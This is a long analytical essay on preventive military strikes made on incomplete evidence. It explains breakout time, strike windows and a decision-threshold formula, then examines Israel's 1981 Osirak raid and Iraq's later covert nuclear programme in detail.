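# Preventive military action on incomplete evidence: Osirak, Iraq 2003, al-Kibar and suspected AI projects

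## Breakout time, strike windows and the two ways of being wrong

Preventive military action is the use of force to stop another state from gaining a dangerous capability. Governments that consider it nearly always work from incomplete evidence, because states can hide weapons work and much of the equipment is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria in 2007. In 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Strikes on Iran followed in 2025 and 2026. The same reasoning has since been applied to artificial intelligence. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether states might go to war over AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks.

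A government in this position can be wrong in two ways. It can believe in, or act on, a programme that does not exist (a false positive), or it can miss one that does (a false negative). Its evidentiary threshold is how probable the programme must be before it acts. The burden of proof is separate and determines whether inconclusive evidence means that the accuser must hold back or that the accused has failed to show innocence.

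### Preventive and preemptive attack

A preemptive attack hits an enemy that the attacker believes is about to strike. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. A preventive attack responds to a more distant danger, usually because the attacker expects the military balance to shift against it. *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study for the US Air Force, describes the motive as "the desire to fight sooner rather than later", and classes both the Osirak raid and the 2003 invasion as preventive. Politicians often call such attacks "preemptive", which matters because international law treats true preemption as self-defence but usually does not treat prevention that way.

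The two kinds of attack also call for different evidence. A government that fears an attack tomorrow can look for massed troops and fuelled aircraft, while one that fears a bomb in five years has to judge whether the rival will acquire the weapon and use it. RAND separates two sources of doubt. One is poor intelligence, which better collection and analysis can sometimes fix. The other is real uncertainty about the future, because a state without the weapon may not have decided whether, how or against whom to use it, and intelligence cannot reveal a decision that the state has not made.

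### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. To make plutonium, a state runs uranium fuel in a reactor, which turns part of the uranium into plutonium, and then chemically separates the plutonium from the spent fuel in a reprocessing plant. Because a reactor alone is not enough, arguments about a suspicious reactor tend to become arguments about whether the state also has a reprocessing plant. To make highly enriched uranium, a state raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, today mostly with centrifuges, from less than one percent in natural uranium to about 90 percent in weapons-grade material. In its safeguards glossary, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) considers that it cannot exclude a bomb once a state has 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

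Safeguards are the accounting, cameras, seals and inspections that the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, inspectors look for three things: declared material that has gone missing, secret production at declared sites, and material or sites that the state never declared. For example, they check whether a state is irradiating undeclared uranium targets in an inspected reactor to produce unreported plutonium. The IAEA offers "credible assurances" and says that absolute assurance is impossible. It also maps the technical paths by which a state could reach a bomb's worth of material, but without judging whether the state intends to take any of them, so governments have to assess intent by other means.

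### Breakout time and the strike window

Breakout time is how long a state would need to obtain the dangerous capability after deciding to do so. For nuclear weapons, that capability is usually enough fissile material for one bomb. Breakout time depends heavily on what the state already holds. By the IAEA's estimates, turning plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into finished bomb components takes seven to ten days. Starting from plutonium in spent fuel takes one to three months, and starting from low-enriched uranium takes three to twelve months. These estimates assume that all the necessary plants exist, that the state has tested its processes and that the non-nuclear parts are ready. They are meant for planning inspections. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that inspectors should be able to detect a theft of material in roughly the time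 that conversion would take.

People use "breakout time" loosely in public debate. The Guardian's *Israel may launch 'symbolic' attack on Iran nuclear facilities* defines it as the period Iran "would need to produce a nuclear bomb", and puts it at a year or more under the 2015 nuclear deal and at a few weeks after the deal had frayed. A few weeks is plausible for producing the fissile material, but a working weapon would take longer. In Israel Hayom's *Window of opportunity to attack Iran is now narrower* (2022), the weapons expert Eli Bar-On also distinguished having the material from having an operational capability, and said the gap between them might give Israel a last chance to strike.

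That chance is a strike window, the period in which the target can still be attacked with acceptable consequences. Bar-On had in mind a window that outlasts the breakout, but a window can also close years before one. Fresh reactor fuel is only weakly radioactive, but running the reactor fills the fuel with intensely radioactive waste, which bombing could scatter over people living nearby. In the Jewish Virtual Library's *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility*, the Israeli government gave two possible dates for Osirak's start-up, early July and early September 1981, and argued that no Israeli government could have contemplated a raid after that because of the fallout over Baghdad. Israel was justifying a raid it had just carried out. Estimates of when Iraq might have a bomb ranged from a year or two to five to ten years, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).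 On Israel's account, the window would therefore close within weeks or months, while by the longest estimate the bomb could have been a decade away.

A strike window can also close because the target becomes too hard to destroy. *Restraining an Ally* (2018) recounts that in 2011 and 2012 Israel repeatedly signalled that it might attack Iran before the Iranian programme became resilient to an Israeli strike. Ehud Barak, then defence minister, called the point of no return a "zone of immunity", which he later described in Tablet as the stage at which the damage and delay Israel could inflict would be too small to justify an attack. The Washington Institute noted that Barak's deadline, which he put at "probably three quarters" of a year, held whether or not Iran was able to build a weapon in the coming years. Iran could enter the zone by spreading its work over more sites and fortifying them.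 The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) pointed out that an attack timed to that deadline would hit a latent capability and "not an actual nuclear weapons program".

A strike window therefore depends on the attacker as much as on the target. Heavier bombs and better weather both lengthen it, though neither is evidence of what the other side is building. Monash Lens' *Israel's attack on Iran* (2025) lists clear summer nights among the conditions that made up Israel's operational window that June.

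### How probable is probable enough?

Suppose a government must choose now between attacking a suspected programme and leaving it alone for good. Let p be the probability that the programme is real. In the United States, the most formal judgement of this kind is a National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the intelligence agencies' joint view and records any dissents. Let F be the harm done by attacking an innocent target, M the expected harm from a real programme left alone, and s the share of M that an attack would avert.

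If the government holds back, its expected loss is pM. If it attacks, it loses F when the target is innocent and the unaverted part of M when the target is guilty, which comes to (1 − p)F + p(1 − s)M. Attacking is the better choice when

pM > (1 − p)F + p(1 − s)M.

Subtracting p(1 − s)M from both sides leaves psM > (1 − p)F, and solving for p gives the threshold:

p > F / (F + sM).

If F = 20 and M = 80, in any common unit, and an attack ends the danger for good (s = 1), the threshold is 20/(20 + 80), or 20 percent. On these numbers, a government could be right to bomb a target it was fairly sure was innocent. If the attack merely delays the programme and averts a quarter of the harm, s falls to 0.25 and the threshold rises to 20/(20 + 20), or 50 percent. In Barak's zone of immunity, s is close to zero, so the threshold is close to 100 percent. If an attack would make matters worse by driving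 the target to try harder, s is negative and no probability is high enough to justify it.

So the formula does not support the idea that a state must always wait for proof. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It shows that peace holds when everyone can see who is arming. When a state can arm unseen, it may be tempted to do so before its rivals can stop it, and the rivals, knowing this, may strike without conclusive evidence.

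The formula's simplifications mostly favour attack. It leaves out the harm that comes from attacking a state that does have a programme, which may fight back. If C stands for that harm, the threshold becomes F/(F + sM − C). With C = 20, the threshold in the first example rises from 20 to 25 percent. In the second, the attack does as much harm as it prevents, so it is never worthwhile. RAND makes the general point in a note to its own framework, saying that leaders need to know both how much better attacking is than being attacked and how much worse it is than the status quo. M also needs care. It is the expected harm from a real programme, allowing for the chance that the state never finishes the weapon or never uses it. A leader who enters the worst case instead can lower the threshold almost as far as they like. With M at 1,980 and the other numbers as in the first example, it drops to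 1 percent.

Moving p substantially requires diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that is much more likely if the suspicion is true than if it is false. Suppose analysts start at 10 percent and learn that the suspect has bought a certain kind of equipment. If nine in ten weapons programmes would buy it, and so would eight in ten civilian ones, the probability rises only to about 11 percent. If only one in twenty civilian programmes would buy it, the same purchase raises the probability to 67 percent. A large amount of dual-use equipment can therefore look damning and still be weak evidence of a weapons programme.

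### Losing the option to wait

A short strike window matters because it takes away a third choice that governments usually have, which is to wait and learn more. The length of the window is not in the formula, because F, M, s and p all describe an attack made now and would be the same with or without a deadline next month.

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the threshold to medicine in 1975, and *The threshold model revisited* sets out their derivation, which has the same structure as the one above. In examples from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, a doctor may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but will want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy. But the single threshold applies "when no further diagnostic tests are available", according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous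 meningitis*. When a test is available, *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains, there are two thresholds, and the doctor does best to test first if the probability of disease falls between them.

The same thing happens with a suspected weapons programme. With F = 20, M = 80 and s = 1 as before, suppose an inspection gives the right answer nine times in ten, whether the programme is real or not. Assume also that waiting for the result does no harm and that an attack afterwards would work just as well. Inspecting first is then the best choice for any probability between about 3 and 69 percent. If the window will close before the inspectors report, inspecting first is no longer an option, and attacking is the better choice only when the probability is above 20 percent.

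| Probability that the programme is real | Best choice if inspectors can report in time | Best choice if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Leave it alone | Leave it alone |
| 10% | Inspect first | Leave it alone |
| 40% | Inspect first | Attack |
| 80% | Attack | Attack |

At 40 percent, the deadline changes the best choice from "inspect" to "attack". This lowers the standard of proof only in a loose sense. A government with more time would have held out for much stronger evidence, but the deadline does not change the comparison between attacking and doing nothing. At 10 percent, the same deadline changes the best choice from "inspect" to "leave it alone". A government that attacks at 10 percent because time is running out accepts an expected loss of 18 instead of 8, and treats the lost chance to find out more as if it were evidence.

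Lawyers have run into the same confusion. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), Michael Schmitt defends a test under which a state may strike in the "last window of opportunity". His original 2003 wording set two separate conditions: the window had to be closing, and the attack to be averted had to be almost certain. Applying the test to Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025, he accepts the likely near-term acquisition of a weapon in place of possession, partly because Iran could soon have put a finished weapon beyond reach underground. He also argues that the defender should have more leeway when the danger is graver. That is a claim about M and broadly fits the formula. But his further suggestion, that a state which makes threats should bear the risk that others misread them, shifts the burden of proof.

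*The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025), a reply on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objects that nobody has said how likely the acquisition must be before a state may strike, and that the test makes good-faith mistakes too easy. It also asks whether a state with weaker bombs could lawfully strike much earlier than the United States, which can destroy deeper bunkers. This shows the problem with treating a closing window as a reason for suspicion, since two governments could have the same evidence about the same reactor and the one with weaker bombs would need less proof.

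Leaders can be wrong to believe that their window for a strike is closing. RAND judged that Israel faced a closing window in 1981 but the United States did not in 2003. Any decision to strike early raises two factual questions besides the one about the weapons: whether time was short, and whether leaders who thought so gave up only the option to wait or also lowered their threshold for striking. The decisions on Osirak, Iraq, al-Kibar and Iran are documented well enough to examine both questions in each case.

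## Israel's decision to bomb the Osirak reactor in 1981

Osirak was a French research reactor at Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear centre outside Baghdad. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, and in 1975 it agreed to sell Iraq an Osiris-type reactor and a much smaller second reactor instead.

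Engineers use a reactor like this to test how materials placed in its core stand up to neutrons. The core sits in a pool of water, and the reactor produces no electricity. Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven National Laboratory put Osirak's output at 40 to 70 megawatts of heat, in testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981). The fuel was 93 percent uranium-235, which is weapons-grade. In the late 1970s France tried to substitute a new fuel called Caramel, enriched to only about 7 percent, too little for a bomb. Iraq refused, and in June 1980 France delivered about 12 kilograms of the original fuel.

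Israel concluded that Iraq wanted a bomb, and some of its evidence was strong. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the reactor purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon, whatever its declared purpose. A government that wanted the reactor only for research would have had good reason not to say that. Iraq had also never signed an armistice with Israel after the war of 1948–49.

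Other evidence was weaker than it looked. Iraq refused Caramel fuel, but French officials themselves told Israel's ambassador in 1977 that it was untested and was not what Iraq had ordered, according to *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford, 2005). Iraq also bought an Italian hot cell, a shielded laboratory for handling intensely radioactive material. Ford argues that Iraq could have had only one use for it. Technicians can separate plutonium in hot cells, but research centres with no weapons programme also use them, for example to prepare medical isotopes.

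The US government read the evidence slightly more cautiously than Israel did. In July 1979, American diplomats told Italy of their "strong belief" that Iraq was pursuing a nuclear capability, according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* (2021). The US ambassador to Israel, Samuel Lewis, briefed Prime Minister Menachem Begin in December 1980, and recounted the briefing in *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (Lewis, 1981), a cable he sent two days after the raid. He had told Begin that the United States had "no hard evidence" that Iraq intended to build nuclear weapons, but that the programme was bigger and faster than Iraq seemed to need, and that Washington believed Iraq wanted the option of building them. American and Israeli experts basically agreed on how far Iraq had got, and differed slightly on when it could explode a device.

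A year before that briefing, according to Reiter, Saddam had ordered his scientists to build a weapon. Israel was therefore probably right about his intentions, but what Iraq could do with this reactor, and how soon, was much less clear.

### Two ways to use the reactor for a bomb

Iraq did not have enough reactor fuel to make a bomb directly from the uranium in it. *Safeguards and Tamuz*, by the IAEA's head of safeguards, Gruemm, put the French fuel at about 12.5 kilograms, about half of what the agency counts as enough for a bomb. Inspectors accounted for all of the fuel when it arrived in June 1980, in January 1981, and in November 1981, after the raid.

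Ford, following the Israeli journalist Shlomo Nakdimon, reports that Begin favoured military action at a cabinet meeting on 14 October 1980 but still wanted more talks with French and American diplomats. By this account, Israel's ambassador in Washington told him shortly afterwards that Iraq held 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and Begin called an emergency meeting and urged the cabinet to approve an attack in principle. Unless the figure included Soviet fuel for Iraq's older reactor, it was more than double the true amount, an error that mattered because 30 kilograms would have been enough for a bomb.

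Further French deliveries could have made the number correct. Gruemm accepted that with more than a bomb's worth of fresh fuel on site, Iraq could in theory build a weapon quickly, and he planned to send inspectors every two weeks from that point. According to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), France secretly irradiated the fuel before delivery, which makes it dangerous to handle, and shipped only one load at a time. In November 1981 inspectors found that 38 of the 39 fuel assemblies were irradiated, although the large reactor had never run, which fits this account. France told Washington about these measures. It is unclear whether anyone told Israel, according to an introduction to the declassified documents that appears as Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021).

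The other method was to make plutonium. The highly enriched fuel yields very little of it, so Iraq would have had to add natural or depleted uranium, which it had bought in 1979. According to Gruemm, the most productive arrangement would have been to place 15 to 20 elements of this uranium among the fuel and surround the core with a blanket of the same material. Technicians would later separate the plutonium from the uranium in hot cells.

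Estimates of the yield differed enormously. Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's director general, gave his estimate in the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981). Roger Richter, an IAEA inspector who had just resigned, gave the highest estimate.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| US Congressional Research Service | One warhead's worth in 10 to 30 years | Reiter |
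| CIA | About 1 kg | Reiter |
| Iraqi scientists, late 1979 | About 2 kg | Reiter |
| France | About 4 kg | Reiter |
| Israel | About 8 kg | Reiter |
| Eklund, IAEA | Perhaps up to about 8 kg | UN Security Council |
| Gruemm, IAEA | 8 to 16 kg at best | Gruemm |
| Richter | Up to 24 kg | Senate Foreign Relations Committee |

Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could make differ largely because they rest on different assumptions. The IAEA calculated the output if Iraq rearranged the reactor to make as much plutonium as possible, while the Congressional Research Service estimated what was likely. The IAEA condemned the raid, but its maximum was at least as high as Israel's. They disagreed about whether Iraq could have come close to that maximum. Gruemm pointed out that making plutonium at that rate would have used several full loads of fuel a year, and Iraq could not make the fuel itself.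 On the Iraqi scientists' own figure, the reactor would have needed about four years to produce 8 kilograms of plutonium, the amount the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb.

### Whether anyone would have noticed

Richter had been the only American in the IAEA section that covered Iraq. He testified to the Senate committee on 19 June 1981 that Iraq had embarked on a weapons programme and that IAEA inspectors would not have detected it. He added in *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector* that only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had inspected Iraq since 1976, and that they had to give notice of their visits and had limited authority once they arrived. The State Department admitted that he had already sent the US mission to the IAEA a warning in 1980, according to JTA's *Likelihood emerges State Dept may never report on review of U.S. arms*.

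The committee printed a reply headed "IAEA comments", although US officials appear to have written it and then checked it with the agency. They agreed with Richter that the inspections so far would not have detected plutonium production in a running reactor. But the reactor had never run, so there was no plutonium to find. The IAEA was planning cameras and other measures for when it started running, and its agreement with Iraq already allowed up to 50 inspector-days a year at each French reactor, including some unannounced visits. The officials also objected that Richter had left out the fuel supply. Gruemm added that this "former inspector" had never been to Iraq.

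Kouts gave the committee a more useful answer, because he conceded that the IAEA's accounting of nuclear material would probably miss secret plutonium production. But he expected people to see it. The uranium added to make plutonium would give off perhaps a tenth as much heat as the core and need its own cooling system. Moving it would take heavy shielded containers, and processing it would release detectable fission products. Reiter counts about 1,200 separate movements of radioactive rods to make a single weapon. French technicians, who filed daily reports, would have been in the building throughout.

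The war with Iran showed how these arrangements could break down. After Iranian aircraft bombed Tuwaitha on 30 September 1980, the foreign technicians left the site. In December the French who had stayed near Baghdad still could not get to the fuel, though they believed nobody had tampered with it. IAEA inspectors returned only in January. They found nothing missing, but for more than three months neither they nor the French had been able to check the fuel.

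Israel's case for the strike rested less on the risk that Iraq would build a bomb in secret than on doubt that international pressure would stop Iraq after a discovery. The Christian Science Monitor's *Israel's raid*, which drew on interviews with Israeli scientists, reported that inspections and the French presence would almost certainly have exposed any military use of the reactor before Iraq had a bomb. The physicist Yuval Ne'eman told an Austrian magazine that safeguards work as long as a state respects them, but that a state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) at three months' notice.

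This is a good objection, and Gruemm granted part of it when he wrote that detection deters mainly through the sanctions that follow. But at Osirak, one sanction would have been hard for Iraq to escape, the loss of French fuel. If Iraq had expelled the French and the inspectors in June 1981, it would have had less than a bomb's worth of enriched uranium and no way to keep a plutonium reactor supplied. The danger depended on France continuing to send fuel after catching Iraq cheating, or on Iraq first collecting enough fresh fuel to make a bomb without running the reactor.

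### The argument inside Israel

Begin rejected this kind of reasoning. When Lewis brought him American reassurances in August 1980, he answered that Israel did not intend to "rely on promises". The Nazis had murdered his parents and most of his family, and Ford describes the Holocaust as the main influence on how he saw the reactor. Lewis was certain that the chief of staff, Rafael Eitan, and the agriculture minister, Ariel Sharon, kept pressing Begin to attack.

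The opponents were also senior, and included Yigael Yadin, the deputy prime minister; Yehoshua Sagi, the head of military intelligence; and Yitzhak Hofi, the head of Mossad, the foreign intelligence service. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak*, critics feared a wider Middle East war. They also expected Iraq to build another reactor and protect it better, so that Israel would take a great risk for a short delay. Critics could make these arguments even if they believed Iraq was seeking a bomb. In the terms of the threshold formula, they thought an attack would avert little of the harm and cause a good deal of its own. After the Iranian raid drove the technicians away, Sagi and Hofi could also argue that the immediate danger had passed, and they urged Begin to call off the strike.

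They also disagreed about how long Iraq would need, with estimates of either one to two years or five to ten. The shorter estimate was possible only if several things went right for Iraq. Kouts thought Iraq would need about a year to make the plutonium and perhaps another to put it into a usable form, provided Iraq had already done the design work. Turning the device into a weapon would then take a further, unknown period. The first year also assumes a yield near the top of the table, a steady supply of French fuel and nobody raising the alarm. If any of these assumptions fails, the estimate moves towards the longer one.

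Begin may have heard less dissent than he should have. When Ezer Weizman resigned as defence minister in 1980, Begin took the post himself, and Ford thinks this narrowed the range of views that reached the cabinet. The cabinet approved the attack in principle that October.

Shimon Peres, the opposition leader, made the most direct challenge to the deadline. On 10 May 1981, the day Israel had planned to strike, he wrote to Begin urging him to give up the plan. He argued that the dates officials were quoting were unrealistic, that France might still change the fuel, and that an attack meant to prevent an Iraqi bomb could hasten one. Begin postponed the raid but did not cancel it.

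### What the start-up date showed

The start-up dates that Israel gave left little time to strike, because bombing a running reactor might cause fallout. Lewis understood that American and Israeli analysts agreed that the reactor could start as soon as France shipped the remaining fuel and Iraq installed it. He therefore wrote that the short deadline made sense "once you accept" Begin's premise that an Iraqi weapons capability would become an unacceptable risk to Israel within one, two or three years.

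The start-up date does not support that premise. Iraq would have started the reactor that summer whether it wanted plutonium or medical isotopes, so the date was not evidence of a weapons programme. Nor did it mean that a bomb was near, because Iraq could not begin making plutonium until start-up, and on Kouts's timetable a bomb was then at least two years away. Begin's deadline showed little more than how long Israel had to bomb the reactor.

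Lewis believed that Israel had been ready to attack the reactor in the autumn of 1980 but held back because Iran attacked it first. The reactor could not start while the technicians were gone, so Israel shelved the plan until they returned in early 1981. On this account, Israel timed the attack according to the work on the reactor, not new information about Iraqi weapons.

The deadline probably did little to make Begin accept weaker evidence. He was already asking for urgent American help in July 1980, about a year before the reactor was due to start, and the cabinet decided in principle to attack that October. He was prepared to act on limited evidence because he had thought from the beginning that the harm from an Iraqi bomb would be unbearable. The deadline did help him argue against opponents such as Sagi. A government that has five or ten years would normally wait and watch, but Begin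 could reply that within months it would be too late to attack the reactor.

That reply holds for the reactor, but the reactor was only one part of what Iraq needed. After start-up, Iraq would still have depended on French fuel, and Israel could have kept pressing France, or perhaps attacked the hot cells instead. France also had some control over the deadline, because the reactor could not start without the next shipment.

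Israel had reason to be frustrated with diplomacy. Ford lists more than a dozen approaches to French leaders from 1975 onwards, which achieved almost nothing. The American effort had faltered too. Lewis had no more of these exchanges with Begin after December 1980, when the Carter administration was about to leave office, and he thought this may have contributed to the decision. But François Mitterrand, who became president of France in May 1981, was friendlier to Israel than his predecessors and more supportive of strict nuclear export controls. Discouragingly, his foreign minister said on 26 May that France would honour its existing agreements. Even so, Israel gave the new government less than three weeks before bombing the reactor. After the raid, France decided that it would supply a rebuilt reactor only with Caramel fuel, but nobody can say whether it would have insisted on this if Israel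 had not attacked.

The physicist Richard Wilson, who inspected the bombed reactor in December 1982, rejected the claim that attacking Osirak once it was running would have contaminated Baghdad. If he was right, Israel did not need to strike in the summer of 1981 to avoid contaminating the city.

Begin also faced an election, which his party, Likud, won on 30 June, three weeks after the raid. Critics accused him of bombing the reactor to win. Ford, who considers domestic politics the main reason for the order, notes that Begin trailed Peres in the polls in May and that inflation had passed 120 percent in 1980. Lewis, more guarded, wrote that electoral considerations were "not totally absent", and thought that Begin may also have wanted to warn Syria, which had moved missiles into Lebanon. The cabinet's decision the previous October counts against Ford's view, since it came long before the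 campaign. The election may still have affected the date. Begin believed that Peres would never order the strike, so losing office, like the reactor's start-up, would have ended the chance to attack.

### The raid, Resolution 487 and the Begin doctrine

On Sunday 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s, escorted by F-15s, flew low over Jordan and Saudi Arabia and destroyed the reactor in under two minutes. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. That evening Sagi, who had argued against the strike, called in the American military attachés to tell them about it. They wrote in *Israel Air Force Makes Long Range Strike* (U.S. State Department, 1981), now declassified, that he smiled more than they had seen him do in a long time and that they could not tell whether he was pleased or nervous. U.S. intelligence analysts judged in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) that the raid had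 been a significant setback for Iraq but had probably not changed its long-range ambitions.

After the raid, Israel wrongly announced that its bombs had destroyed a secret laboratory 40 metres under the reactor. It later corrected the depth to 4 metres. Eklund told the Security Council that inspectors knew the room well. The room was a vault for the machinery that moved the control rods, and its concrete and steel ceiling blocked the radiation needed to produce plutonium there.

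The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487 on 19 June. It strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and called on Israel to refrain from such acts or threats in future. It also called on Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards urgently, and considered Iraq entitled to redress. The Council described the bombing of a safeguarded reactor as a "serious threat to the entire safeguards regime" (quoted in London Review of Books, 1991). States would have less reason to accept inspections if doing so did not protect them from attack. Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections, while Israel had not joined the treaty or accepted inspections of its reactor at Dimona.

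The United States voted for the resolution and suspended delivery of four F-16s. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, thought Begin "must have taken leave of his senses", according to *Israeli Attack on Iraq*, from the British Embassy in Washington. The rest of the administration was milder. Documents in *The Osirak Air Raid*, from the University of Maryland Digital Archive, show that on 12 June President Reagan approved a plan to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment". Three days later his national security adviser told him he did not have to decide whether Israel had broken the US law limiting its use of American weapons to purposes such as legitimate self-defence. The deliveries resumed within months.

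Walter Stoessel, the acting secretary of state, told the Senate committee that Israel had not exhausted diplomacy and that Washington had "serious misgivings" of its own about the Iraqi programme. American officials did not say publicly that Israel had too little evidence. Because the administration left open whether Israel had acted in self-defence, it never had to say how much evidence would have justified the raid.

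Begin declared that Israel would not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against it, a policy that became known as the Begin doctrine. Ford gives two versions of it. In one, Israel will not tolerate nuclear weapons in the region. In the other, it will not let a hostile neighbour build a reactor that threatens its survival. Under the second version, a government can act once a hostile state has a dangerous enough reactor, without establishing how soon that state could build a bomb or whether it has decided to build one. The burden of proof falls on the hostile state to show that the reactor is harmless. Iraq had accepted IAEA inspections at Osirak, but Begin did not consider them sufficient.

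## Iraq's hidden programme and the intelligence surprise of 1991

Israel's raid destroyed the reactor but left Iraq with its scientists and its French fuel. In September 1981, according to Reiter, Saddam brought the country's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, back from detention and told him to build a nuclear weapon in secret. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was in ruins while his team worked elsewhere. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis how to disperse their plants and hide the heat they gave off.

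### What the raid changed in Iraq

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that the raid had mixed effects. It triggered a covert weapons programme "that did not previously exist", but it also pushed Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium.

Her sources included Jafar and other scientists, whom she interviewed after the 2003 invasion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. She concluded that before the raid the programme lacked steady political direction and had no large facilities outside the inspectors' view. *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike Against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Shepard, 2011) quotes a 2010 column in which she wrote that Iraq had no organisation, staff or funding dedicated to acquiring nuclear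 weapons until June 1981, but had all of them three months later.

This seems to conflict with Reiter's report that in 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a nuclear weapon. Reiter took that order from the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist. Saddam's son-in-law called Hamza a "professional liar", and a former inspector accused him of exaggerating. Saddam did want nuclear weapons, and told aides privately between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed them to confront Israel. But Braut-Hegghammer claims that he had not yet given anyone the means to build them.

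Jafar told inspectors that the raid was a good catalyst for enrichment and that the programme could not have gone ahead without it. David Albright, a physicist who took part in the inspections, reports this in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997). Jafar had a motive to say this, because it presents the Iraqi bomb as a response to Israel. Iraqi scientists were already studying enrichment before the raid, so Iraq might have started a programme anyway, perhaps later and on a smaller scale.

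By one account that Reiter cites, the programme grew after the raid from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. For years the results were poor. Braut-Hegghammer's *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016) describes how, in 1985, the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, and nobody wanted to tell him. Saddam eventually put his son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, in charge, and Kamel bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere.

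American analysts had foreseen some of this. According to The Independent, the State Department's intelligence branch judged in August 1981, ten weeks after the raid, that the bombing had temporarily set Iraq back by limiting its access to material and foreign help, but might have increased its interest in a bomb.

### Whether the raid kept Iraq from getting a bomb

Many defenders of the raid accept that Iraq kept trying to build a bomb, but argue that the delay was what mattered. Barak put the delay at up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, argued that a much shorter delay was enough. In his view, the raid only had to keep Iraq from having a bomb by the Gulf War of 1991, because the sanctions and inspections that followed Iraq's defeat stopped its weapons programme for good. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during that war, thanked the Israeli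 pilots for making his job easier.

In Reiter's opinion, Jeremy Tamsett made the best technical case for this view. Tamsett argued that the raid ended Iraq's plutonium route and forced it to turn to uranium enrichment, which it could not master in time.

Reiter doubts that the raid succeeded, because the reactor's plutonium output was low and any cheating would probably have led to a fuel cut-off. He adds that the raid may have made Saddam more determined. He also objects that Tamsett assumed an output of 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, higher than even Richter's figure. Iraq did start work on a secret plutonium reactor in 1985, but seems to have abandoned it around 1988 without getting beyond theoretical studies.

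Iraq had no bomb in January 1991, but that does not show whether the raid delayed the programme, because one would expect the same outcome if the reactor could never have supplied a bomb.

Reiter also argues that Iraq would have had no bomb by 1991 even with enough plutonium, which would make the reactor irrelevant. Iraq had not finished designing a weapon and still had trouble with the shaped explosives that compress the core and the device that starts the chain reaction. Iraq's own account weakens this argument. Iraq said it formally decided to build weapons only in 1988, because it expected to have its own enriched uranium within a few years. If Iraq timed the design work to fit the supply of material, an earlier supply of plutonium might have brought the design forward too.

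Better evidence could narrow the dispute. Iraqi budgets, staff lists and building plans from before June 1981 would show whether Iraq was already preparing a secret programme, or a plant to separate Osirak's plutonium. French government papers might show whether France would have kept sending weapons-grade fuel through the 1980s, and what it would have done if its technicians had reported suspicious activity.

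For now, Reiter has the stronger case. Osirak could have produced a bomb by 1991 only if France had kept supplying fuel, the foreign technicians had missed or ignored the plutonium production, and the design work had gone faster than it did. Without all three, the raid prevented little. Israel probably closed a route that would not have worked, and Iraq moved to a slower one that no outsider was watching. In the threshold formula, s, the share of the harm that the attack averted, was probably small and may have been negative. *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to* (Carpenter and Grufman, 2011) reports that Braut-Hegghammer warned against using Iraq to predict what a similar attack would do elsewhere.

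### The programme that American intelligence missed

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the United States assembled a coalition to drive it out. That November, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They chose this date because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme, according to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the Robb-Silberman Commission's report to the US president on intelligence failures (2005).

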